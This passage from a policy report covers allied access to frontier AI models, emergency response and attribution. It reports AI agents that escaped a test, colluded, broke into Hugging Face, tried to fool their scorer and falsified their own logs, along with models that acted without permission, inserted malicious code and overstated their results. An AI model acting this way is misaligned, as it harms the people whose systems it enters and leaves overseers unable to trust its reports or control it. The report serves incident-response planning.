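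Later in June, the White House also began to influence who got new models first. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who told Axios that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. On 26 June, OpenAI itself said that it would begin with partners the government had approved, at the administration's request, according to Wingrove and Metz. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI executives also said in a briefing that the voluntary review process promised in the June order did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

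In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that approval would run through Gold Eagle, which appears to be the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order called for. The White House rejected this account. One official told CNBC that the government would not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies' participation was voluntary. An official also said, in a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*, that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

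OpenAI's statement shows that the US government approved partners at least once. The claim that it does so as a standing rule still depends on CNBC's two sources. This uncertainty is a problem for allies, because a Dutch grid operator that wants early access doesn't know whether to apply to OpenAI or to the US government, and would be wise to ask both.

### The September request and the October reversal

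Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to a set of American organisations and said the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners quickly. It gave no reason for leaving out the institute. Anthropic had not linked the decision to the institute's recent discovery that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted, though some readers may have suspected retaliation. The announcement's wording suggests that the US government's involvement is a more likely explanation.

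On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Kelly noted that the two companies had launched three models two days earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. All three were anonymous, but they included officials from both governments, and one of them was defending the request, so it was very probably made.

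An administration official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the developers are "American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Earlier practice does not fit that claim well. British and American testers both worked on Fable 5 in the weeks before its June launch. In early September the British institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, though American agencies may have finished testing it by then.

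The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Narayan confirmed on the record the next day that the institute would keep its access to models before release. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Neither government published terms, so it is unclear what Britain offered, if anything, or whether American agencies still go first.

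### Whether allies should wait until America is protected

The administration had a serious reason for the September request. A government's first duty is to its own citizens, and American companies and agencies are among the most attractive targets for attackers. Each extra tester also raises the risk of a leak. A short wait could leave everyone safer if the United States repairs shared software quickly and quietly, because those repairs also reach customers abroad.

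The argument holds only if the wait ends. A country's computer systems never become completely secure, because some old equipment never gets repaired and new models keep finding new flaws. The June order limits the government's window to 30 days, but the reported September request had no public end date. A rule that allies must wait until American systems are secure could therefore postpone sharing indefinitely, even if that isn't its purpose.

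It also assumes that attackers will not catch up in the meantime. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how long that might take. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. American reviews will not delay such models, because the August framework exempts them.

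A rough calculation shows what the delay costs. Suppose that an ally starts to prepare s months after a closed model's release, needs r months to protect its most important systems, and has g months before attackers can download something similar. The number of months for which it is exposed is then

max(0, s + r − g)

Suppose g is four months, the low end of the institute's estimate, and the ally needs five months for repairs. If it gets access a month before release (s = −1), it finishes just in time. If it starts on release day, it is exposed for one month, and if it starts two months later, it is exposed for three. Once the ally has no time to spare, each month of delay adds a month of exposure. An ally that could finish its repairs in a few weeks would lose much less by waiting. A thief who copied the weights would shorten g to almost nothing.

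The assumption that American systems can be made safe separately from allied ones is even weaker. American firms have offices, suppliers and customers in allied countries, and American forces use allied ports and power grids. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine, spread within hours to companies around the world, including the American drugmaker Merck.

Giving the United States priority is easier to justify than telling its allies nothing. For a fixed number of days, American agencies could have first claim on the full model and on the engineers who repair software, while allies are warned that a dangerous capability exists and told roughly which systems it threatens. Allied testers could also work alongside the Americans, as they did on Fable 5. This would probably shorten the wait for both sides, because together the testers would find more flaws.

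### Secrecy, leaks and export law

Companies may also withhold information for fear of helping rivals or being fined. Fear of fines is a particular problem for the EU, because the office that receives developers' reports also enforces the AI Act against them. One remedy could be to ban regulators from using what a developer voluntarily tells testers, while leaving them free to investigate the same facts by other means. Each government that receives the information would need to impose this ban itself, because a US ban would not bind EU regulators.

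Commercial fears do not seem to have caused the disputes of 2026, though. Anthropic objected to the June directive, Altman disliked the limits on GPT-5.6, and the British institute had tested both companies' models for years. The companies complied because refusing was risky. By September, Anthropic had lost two products for 18 days, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. A White House request carries weight with a company in that position, even without legal force.

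Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued in response to the Mythos 5.1 decision that governments should make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth". A British law could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. If British law required a test and an American order forbade sharing, a developer could not comply with both and would probably leave Britain, the smaller market.

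The danger of leaks has grown. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) notes that jihadist groups, the main target of shared intelligence after 2001, had little ability to penetrate Western agencies, while China and Russia are trying hard to do so. All five members of the Five Eyes have had serious security failures. But Washington would need to show that sharing with allies adds much to the risk it already runs at home. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, said AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A British tester who uses a model over a connection the developer controls never holds the weights.

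Washington could more fairly ask whether allied testing is safe. In the British evaluation in which two American models acted without permission, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The institute knew of no real harm but called it "a serious security incident", Pinsent Masons reported. American developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic published a review of four cases in which its models reached the open internet during tests that should have been closed. Both countries would benefit from a common standard for isolating models under test, and the United States could reasonably make access conditional on meeting it.

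Over-classification probably played little part in these disputes, since commercial models and most of their test results are unclassified. It will matter more as the NSA's classified tests become the main way to decide which models are dangerous. Allies may then be unable to learn even which models were judged dangerous, unless someone marks the results for release. *The Case for Cooperation*, published by Byman's Washington research centre, CSIS, found that the rules, culture and technology of British and American intelligence lag behind the two governments' promises to share. One remedy is a group whose members agree in advance on how secret its material may be. Byman describes a recent American one, the Framework Intelligence Group, which makes it easier to release Secret-level information to 14 countries, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The group could also be used to share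 warnings about models, if its remit allowed it.

Export law had a much larger effect in 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the June directive was the first known time the United States had used export-control powers in this way. Under export-control rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter of 30 June expressly lifted the restriction on deemed exports. While such a restriction is in force, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco may have to stop work on a model, and a developer who describes a technical weakness to a British official may need a licence.

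A standing exemption for named allied institutes would solve much of this. American export rules already allow some exports to cooperating governments without a separate licence. The exemption could cover supervised testing and warnings about safeguards but exclude model weights. It would have to stay in force during an emergency order, because an exemption that officials could suspend in the same letter as the order would not have helped British testers on 12 June.

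### Doubts about motives

Some American officials and commentators suspect allied testing is a way to regulate American companies from abroad. Trump has said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued that a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look to Washington like an attempt to govern those models. He called any British strategy that relies on Britain's institute for more than two years "unserious".

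British policy gives this suspicion some support. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards, Butcher reported. But Britain's desire for international rules does not make the institute's test results less accurate, and the institute has no power to block a release. Britain could reassure Washington by keeping the testing separate from its push for rules, and by promising in writing to share findings from unreleased American models only with people who defend systems or repair the model.

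Allies have their own doubts about the United States. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a protectionist turn among American AI companies. A policy that gives new models to American organisations first also gives those organisations a commercial advantage. Trump added to the worry in an interview with Axios when he went from discussing America's lead in AI to complaining about European enterprise and British energy policy. Allies also doubt that American intelligence sharing is reliable. Washington paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and then resumed it. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* argued that partners then knew such sharing "can be taken away at any time".

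Allies can judge American motives partly by what ends a restriction. If security is the concern, access should return once testers have finished or the developer has repaired the weakness. If Washington wants leverage, access will return in exchange for something unrelated, such as a trade concession. The June controls ended after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, which fits the first explanation. The September request ended after British lobbying, on unpublished terms, so it could fit either. The United States could easily remove most of the doubt by publishing the conditions for each restriction and an expiry date when imposing it.

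### What allies can offer in return

These suspicions would matter less if both sides depended on each other equally. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," Trump told Axios. Most allies have no frontier developer, so they cannot respond in kind when Washington withholds a model, though several have something else the United States wants.

| What an ally can offer | Strongest examples | Why it may not secure access |
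| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing skill | Britain's AI Security Institute | Testers fall behind once they lose access to new models |
| Intelligence | Britain; Australia on parts of Asia; Estonia on Russia; South Korea's human sources | Agencies usually trade it for other intelligence, and AI developers are outside that exchange |
| Chip-making equipment and materials | The Netherlands and Japan | Withholding them would hurt the ally's own companies and slow AI development everywhere |
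| Market access | The European Union | Threats would confirm American suspicions about foreign control |

Britain has substantial skill in testing AI models. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the institute had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. In the institute's April tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. An American agency that received this result learned something it might not have had the staff to find out itself.

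Allies have long traded intelligence for other things they need, and small countries can do this too. Byman writes that some allies have officials in places such as Iran and North Korea, where Americans can hardly go, and that Australia covers its part of Asia so thoroughly that the United States does not duplicate the work. Such intelligence could matter for AI, because a human source inside a foreign laboratory may be the only way to learn of an unreleased model. But the trade is awkward to arrange, because the Australian agency that collects the intelligence does not need early access to Mythos, while the hospital that does need it has nothing to give the NSA. A government would have to bargain on behalf of both, at a level where ministers can weigh their interests against each other.

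The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies make many of the other tools and materials. This gives the Netherlands and Japan more leverage than their lack of frontier developers suggests. So far, the United States has secured cooperation on supply chains without giving reliable access to models in return. The EU and several European governments could have sought a guarantee of access before joining Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. They joined in late June, while Washington was still restricting their access to Fable and Mythos, according to Axios.

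The EU's large market matters more to companies than to the White House. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks, which suggests that a large market does not secure quick access. The EU has also been careful not to bargain away its rules, and a European Commission spokesperson told Axios in July that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

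Of these, testing skill is probably the best basis for a bargain, because it serves the American goal of securing systems quickly. An ally could offer to test each new model at the same time as CAISI, within an agreed number of days, and to give American officials the full results before anyone else. Few countries besides Britain could make that offer today. Smaller allies could specialise, as Singapore and Japan have begun to do with tests in their own languages, or they could test models against the equipment they know best. For example, a Dutch team could test how a model behaves against the controllers in Dutch power stations, and trade the results with American utilities that use the same controllers.

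## What allies can do together in an AI emergency

Allies take months to negotiate access, but they may have only hours to respond to an emergency. An AI-induced crisis is an event in which an AI system causes or greatly worsens serious harm faster than the first organisation or country affected can contain it alone. Most serious incidents never become crises. For example, a model that leaks one hospital's records causes a serious incident, while a model that breaks into hospitals in six countries over a weekend causes a crisis.

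### Three kinds of emergency

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, sorts possible AI crises into malicious use, malfunction and systemic failure. Responders need slightly different categories, because their first action depends on whether people are misusing a model, a system has escaped its operators' control, or someone has taken a copy of a dangerous model.

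| Emergency | What responders need to know first | First action | Who can take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People misuse a model | Which model and accounts, who the targets are, what the attack looks like on a network | Suspend the accounts and warn the targets | The developer; if the model is open, only the targets can protect themselves |
| A system acts outside its operators' control | Where it is running, which passwords it holds, whether it has left tools or copies elsewhere | Stop the system, cancel its passwords and save the logs | The operator, its cloud provider and the owners of any system it has entered |
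| Someone steals or leaks a dangerous model | Whether the copy is complete, what the model can do without safeguards, what hardware it needs | Close the way in, then warn defenders to expect an attacker who has the model | The developer and government agencies; nobody can recall the copy |

The wrong first action can fail or make things worse. Investigators who find a human intruder sometimes watch for a while before acting, to learn who it is. If the intruder is a runaway AI system, watching gives it time to spread. Suspending accounts won't stop a thief who runs stolen model weights on private computers.

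Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure of the main AI providers could disrupt banking, healthcare and food distribution. In such an outage, allies would mostly need to restore service, which depends less on secret information.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Responders may not know at first which kind of emergency they have. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The break-in at first looked like misuse by an unknown attacker. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards while testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. This account draws on OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

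| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents leave one another notes on an internal server and reach the internet | One OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | On-call staff trace the scanning to a test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that an intruder has taken over the server, rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI; JFrog, which makes the server's software, learns of the flaw on 6 July |
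| 8–13 July | Agents get out again and, from 11 July, enter Hugging Face's main systems | Apparently nobody at OpenAI; Hugging Face detects an intruder that week or early the next |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but nobody knows which model is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected | Neither company sees the connection |
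| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests, about five and a half hours later | OpenAI, which still sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find that it matches | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role | The public |

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

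OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days from the first intrusion into Hugging Face's main systems to work out the cause. The AI agents had finished most of the attack in about two days. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did but couldn't tell which model it was, and OpenAI, which had the model and its logs, didn't know there was a victim. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The companies managed this without a government, but it helped that they already did business together, and two companies in different countries that didn't know each other might have taken longer.

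METR, an independent American evaluator, then examined the agents' behaviour. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others.

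On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Even an honest first account from the company that ran the system can therefore be wrong about the motive. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some false entries, all of them small. Responders should therefore check an AI system's logs against the victim's logs.

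It is also unclear how much the defenders contributed to ending the attack. OpenAI said Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its systems. METR found that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not say why so many ended at once.

METR's investigation covered only events up to 13 July, so it left out the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network. It also did not assess OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR said the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, and it said those agents were often unreliable. It admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its findings.

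### What governments learned about the break-in

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, in separate cases, had informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident only on 20 July and announced it the next day, so the Commission can have had little more than a day's notice of that link.

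Less is known about other governments. Hugging Face did not name the law enforcement agencies it told. OpenAI's account of its initial response describes contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and outside experts but mentions no government. Neither company's account shows whether American officials warned any ally. In a letter on 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the British Parliament's science committee, was still asking the AI minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

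European law may not fully cover a case like this. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption could apply to the research model, which did most of the damage, but it is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already supplying to outside users. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and a regulator could argue that the test became real-world testing when the agents entered another company's systems.

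Even when a company files a report, outsiders may be unable to judge whether it arrived in time. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The European Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### A joint response, step by step

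Allies have legal powers at every step of a response, but almost all of these powers apply only within each ally's own borders. The table shows who can act and what they cannot do alone.

| Step | Who can act | Where the power ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Companies on their own systems; cyber agencies on government networks | An ally cannot search a foreign developer's logs without its consent or help from that country's authorities |
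| First alert | The authority that received the report | It may need the originator's permission to warn another country |
| Shared assessment | AI security institutes, cyber agencies and intelligence agencies | An institute cannot make a foreign company provide the model |
| Containment | Developers and cloud providers under their contracts; courts, police and regulators under national law | An order normally binds only people, companies and computers within the country's jurisdiction |
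| Public warning | Each government, to its own public | It cannot publish an ally's secrets without permission |
| Review | Investigators and regulators with jurisdiction over the company or the victim | Foreign investigators usually need an invitation |

**Detection** may start with the victim, as it did at Hugging Face. Monitoring only developers would have missed the first public sign of that attack. Allied cyber agencies could keep a shared, searchable list of technical traces from break-ins, such as server names and accounts that intruders have used. The name of OpenAI's server and the agents' outside storage account both appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If both companies had submitted their traces, a computer could have matched them in seconds. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to submit anything before 20 July, because it thought its problem was internal. The list would work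 only if companies also submitted traces from unexplained events on their own networks.

A first alert should go out before anyone is sure of the cause. It needs only the time of the event, the type of system affected, what recipients should look for and how confident the sender is. OpenAI's mistaken early account of the motive shows why explanations of the cause should come later. American rules for emergency release would probably allow such an alert if an AI system were already attacking an ally's power grid.

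During the shared assessment, analysts from different countries decide which kind of emergency they face, and they may need a capable AI model to do this. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models for trusted defenders. Allied response teams should arrange such access in advance. They should also keep an open model ready, because a commercial model can become unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did in June.

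Containment usually starts with whoever controls the software. Once JFrog learned from OpenAI about flaws in its product, it could prepare fixes for customers in every country, which no government could have done. Shutting down the AI system itself can take longer than officials might expect. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model and its close relatives, but they found one more version running on 29 July. OpenAI also paused some parts of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

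If a company refuses to stop a system, its home government has the most leverage. But the export controls that American officials used in June govern who may use a technology, so they are poorly suited to stopping a system that an American company runs at home. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model from its own market, and British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. But to get a data centre in Texas shut down, an ally would have to ask Washington or the company.

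Police have partly solved this problem for ordinary cybercrime by acting together. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the network behind Emotet, a widespread type of malware, each acting against the servers within its reach. The same method could work against a runaway AI system that had spread across cloud providers in several countries. Allies would need to prepare contacts and legal papers in advance, because the system could move to other computers before the courts in each country had acted.

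Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency powers that take effect automatically under agreed conditions, limited by courts and public scrutiny. This would save time, but a poorly targeted order could take useful tools from defenders. The conditions should therefore allow officials to stop one account, test or running copy before suspending a whole model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have lost some research time if the tests had been stopped on 27 June, but no customer would have noticed.

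A public warning can go out before the investigation is finished. On 16 July Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, although it didn't know who had attacked it. Allied agencies should publish their warnings at the same time where they can, because an attacker can learn from the first one which weakness defenders have found.

Allied governments currently have the least access at the review stage. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to provide basic facts sooner. The EU has started to build its own capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that its AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies and that the Commission reserves the right to interview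 the companies' staff. Other allies could ask for something closer to the rules on air accidents, under which the countries that designed, built, registered and operated an aircraft may each send a representative to the investigation.

### Two older alert systems

Treaties already require governments to warn one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. These treaties rely on the country where the event happens to send the warning, and that country often has the most to lose from sending it.

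| | Nuclear early notification convention (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An accident that has released or may release radioactive material across a border, with possible safety consequences for another country | An event that may become an international health emergency. Officials ask whether it is serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad or likely to lead to travel or trade limits; two yes answers require a report |
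| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 48 hours to assess an event, then 24 hours to report it |
| Recipient | Countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Outside evidence | Other countries' radiation monitors | WHO may use unofficial reports and ask the government to respond within 24 hours |
| Penalty for silence | None | None |

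Governments wrote the nuclear convention within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Countries have mostly reported accidents when others could see them anyway. Japan informed the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima disaster in 2011. But in 2017 monitors across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no country admitted releasing it. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, while Russia denied responsibility. The levels were too low to threaten health in most of Europe, so the duty to report may not have applied.

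The health regulations have firmer deadlines, but governments have missed them too. WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, after its staff saw a local notice online, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January. Countries that report promptly may suffer for it. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

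The health regulations are the better model for AI. Their four questions can be applied to a threat nobody has seen before. WHO may also act on unofficial reports, so a government cannot delay the whole response by staying silent. The nuclear convention adds the idea of directly warning the countries most at risk. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) also points to the IAEA's standard scale of incidents, which lets officials in different countries understand a report without arguing about terms.

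Neighbouring countries can measure radiation from a nuclear accident, but they cannot detect that someone has copied an AI model's weights. Both treaties also place the duty on governments, although a company is usually the first to know about an AI incident. An AI version would therefore need reporting deadlines for both the company and its government.

Suppose each had 24 hours. If the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, allies might have heard on 22 July, a day after everyone else. If it had started on 5 July, when OpenAI found that an intruder had taken over its server, allies would have heard by 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems. The event that starts the clock therefore matters more than the number of hours. A takeover of a developer's test environment should start the clock, even before anybody outside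 the company is hurt. Reporting this early would produce some false alarms, but allies could keep the reports confidential and limit them to a few agencies, which would also give companies less reason to fear sending them.

### How ready allies are

Most evidence suggests that allies have prepared for parts of an emergency but have not connected those preparations. A March 2026 study by Wilkinson and colleagues found that governments respond best through institutions that already exist. In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, malicious software spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice did not reach them soon enough. Experts in companies and agencies shared information informally and fairly well, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain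 strengthened its national response afterwards, but the attack led to few new international arrangements.

The study proposes that allied AI security institutes form rapid-response teams, ideally under their international network. This makes sense because the institutes know the models and have worked together. But a team from two or three institutes with existing agreements could probably start sooner than one drawn from the full network of ten, and it could call in cyber agencies and other network members as needed.

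Companies' safety policies have a similar weakness. Mengesha argues that they concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what developers, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed. One reason is that a company pays for preparations that mostly benefit others. Mengesha proposes a registry in which each organisation files its plan for a set of imagined emergencies, stating what would make it act and what it would do. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies that filed good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and some could lose a financial bond if they failed to act as promised.

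Nobody has tested the registry, and detailed plans would be valuable to an attacker. Companies may also file vague plans to keep their options open. Still, a plan could improve decisions like the one OpenAI made on 27 June. Its on-call staff had linked agents to a breach of the rules inside the network and had to decide for themselves whether this was serious enough to stop a test. OpenAI has since promised to set severity levels that trigger a response.

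The broadest survey of national readiness, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), comes from a less neutral source. Researchers at two Chinese institutions led the writing, with a co-lead from Cambridge University. The survey assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to 31 August, so it could have missed secret arrangements, including any within the Five Eyes. Fewer than 30% of the countries (seven at most) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey also identified cross-border information exchange and exercises as an evident gap, but its summary gives no separate percentage for them.

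Exercises could show whether those arrangements work, but governments have published little about the results. The American cybersecurity agency CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024 and used them to write a guide for voluntary information sharing. The Five Eyes ministers did not say what they had learned from their national exercises. A useful joint exercise would record how long each step took and where messages stopped. It could copy the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI and Hugging Face took three days from their first contact to realise that they were investigating the same event. One country's team would have the victim's records, another would have the developer's, and the organisers would time how long the teams took to make the connection.

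## How allies establish who was responsible

Matching a victim's records to a developer's, as the teams in that exercise would have to do, identifies the AI model or system that did the damage. Ministers who want to hold someone accountable also need to know who operated it, who built or released it, and whether a state directed the attack or knowingly tolerated it.

Tracing an AI attack can lead to four different parties. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Dutch power company. The agent belongs to a Norwegian software firm, whose account pays for every request, but a criminal gang has stolen the firm's access key and is giving the agent its targets. An intelligence service in a fourth country is paying the gang, and a developer in California built the underlying model. An investigator who traced the attack only as far as the account would accuse the Norwegian firm, which is itself a victim.

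Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys during their break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Responsibility is easier to establish in other cases. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had both built and operated them, and nobody has suggested that a state was behind the break-in.

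### The evidence and who holds it

| Evidence | Usual holders | What it can show | How it misleads or disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider logs (requests, answers and times) | The developer or cloud provider | Which model acted and what its operator asked for | Operators spread work over several providers; companies delete old logs |
| Account and payment records | The developer, resellers, banks | Who paid, and perhaps who operated the system | Stolen keys, false identities, resellers who hide their customers |
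| Model fingerprints | Anyone with the model's weights or enough of its output | Which model acted and which model it came from | Further training changes a model; models pick up one another's habits |
| Network traces (addresses, servers, malicious code) | Victims, internet providers, security companies, intelligence agencies | The attacker's route and tools | Rented servers; code planted to incriminate somebody else |
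| Human sources and intercepted messages | Intelligence agencies | Who gave the order and whether a state knew | Sources lie; agencies may be unable to reveal what they have |

Provider logs are usually the best evidence when people use a model over the internet, but the account behind a request may belong to a reseller. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from Chinese AI developers with those of unrelated customers. The company that holds the logs may also be at fault. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters published the story.

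A model fingerprint is a pattern that distinguishes one model from others. If police seize a server with a model on it, they can compare the model's weights with published ones, and a modified copy usually still closely resembles the original. Text is much weaker evidence of which model produced it. A phishing email is too short to identify the model that wrote it, and a model's output may identify it as ChatGPT only because the model was trained on some of the many ChatGPT answers on the web.

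When an attacker uses a downloadable model, most of the best evidence is never created. The attacker runs the model on private computers, so no provider has logs of its use or an account that could identify the user. Investigators may work out who released the model, but that developer will know no more about the attack than they do. Investigators then have to rely on network traces and intelligence, as they did before AI.

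AI has made network traces harder to interpret. Investigators used to treat a large, skilful operation as a sign that a state was involved. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable clue, because a politically motivated hacker, criminals and a state's spies have each used Claude to attack many victims in ways that until recently required whole teams. Attackers can also plant false clues. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malicious code made to look North Korean, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

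### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September that year. Hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

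The evidence about which model acted is strong, because Anthropic could read the requests in its own logs. Some arrived at several operations per second, too fast for a person to type. But Claude's output often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes included invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. A logged claim of a successful break-in is therefore weak evidence until the victim finds traces of the intruder. Anthropic also saw only the part of the operation that ran through Claude.

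The public evidence of the Chinese state's involvement is much thinner. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attribution but did not publish its grounds for calling the group Chinese or for linking it to the government. It named no person, company or agency. The choice of targets and signs that the hackers handed their access to other teams fit an intelligence service, but they would fit the services of several countries. Chinese officials rejected the accusation and said that China opposes hacking.

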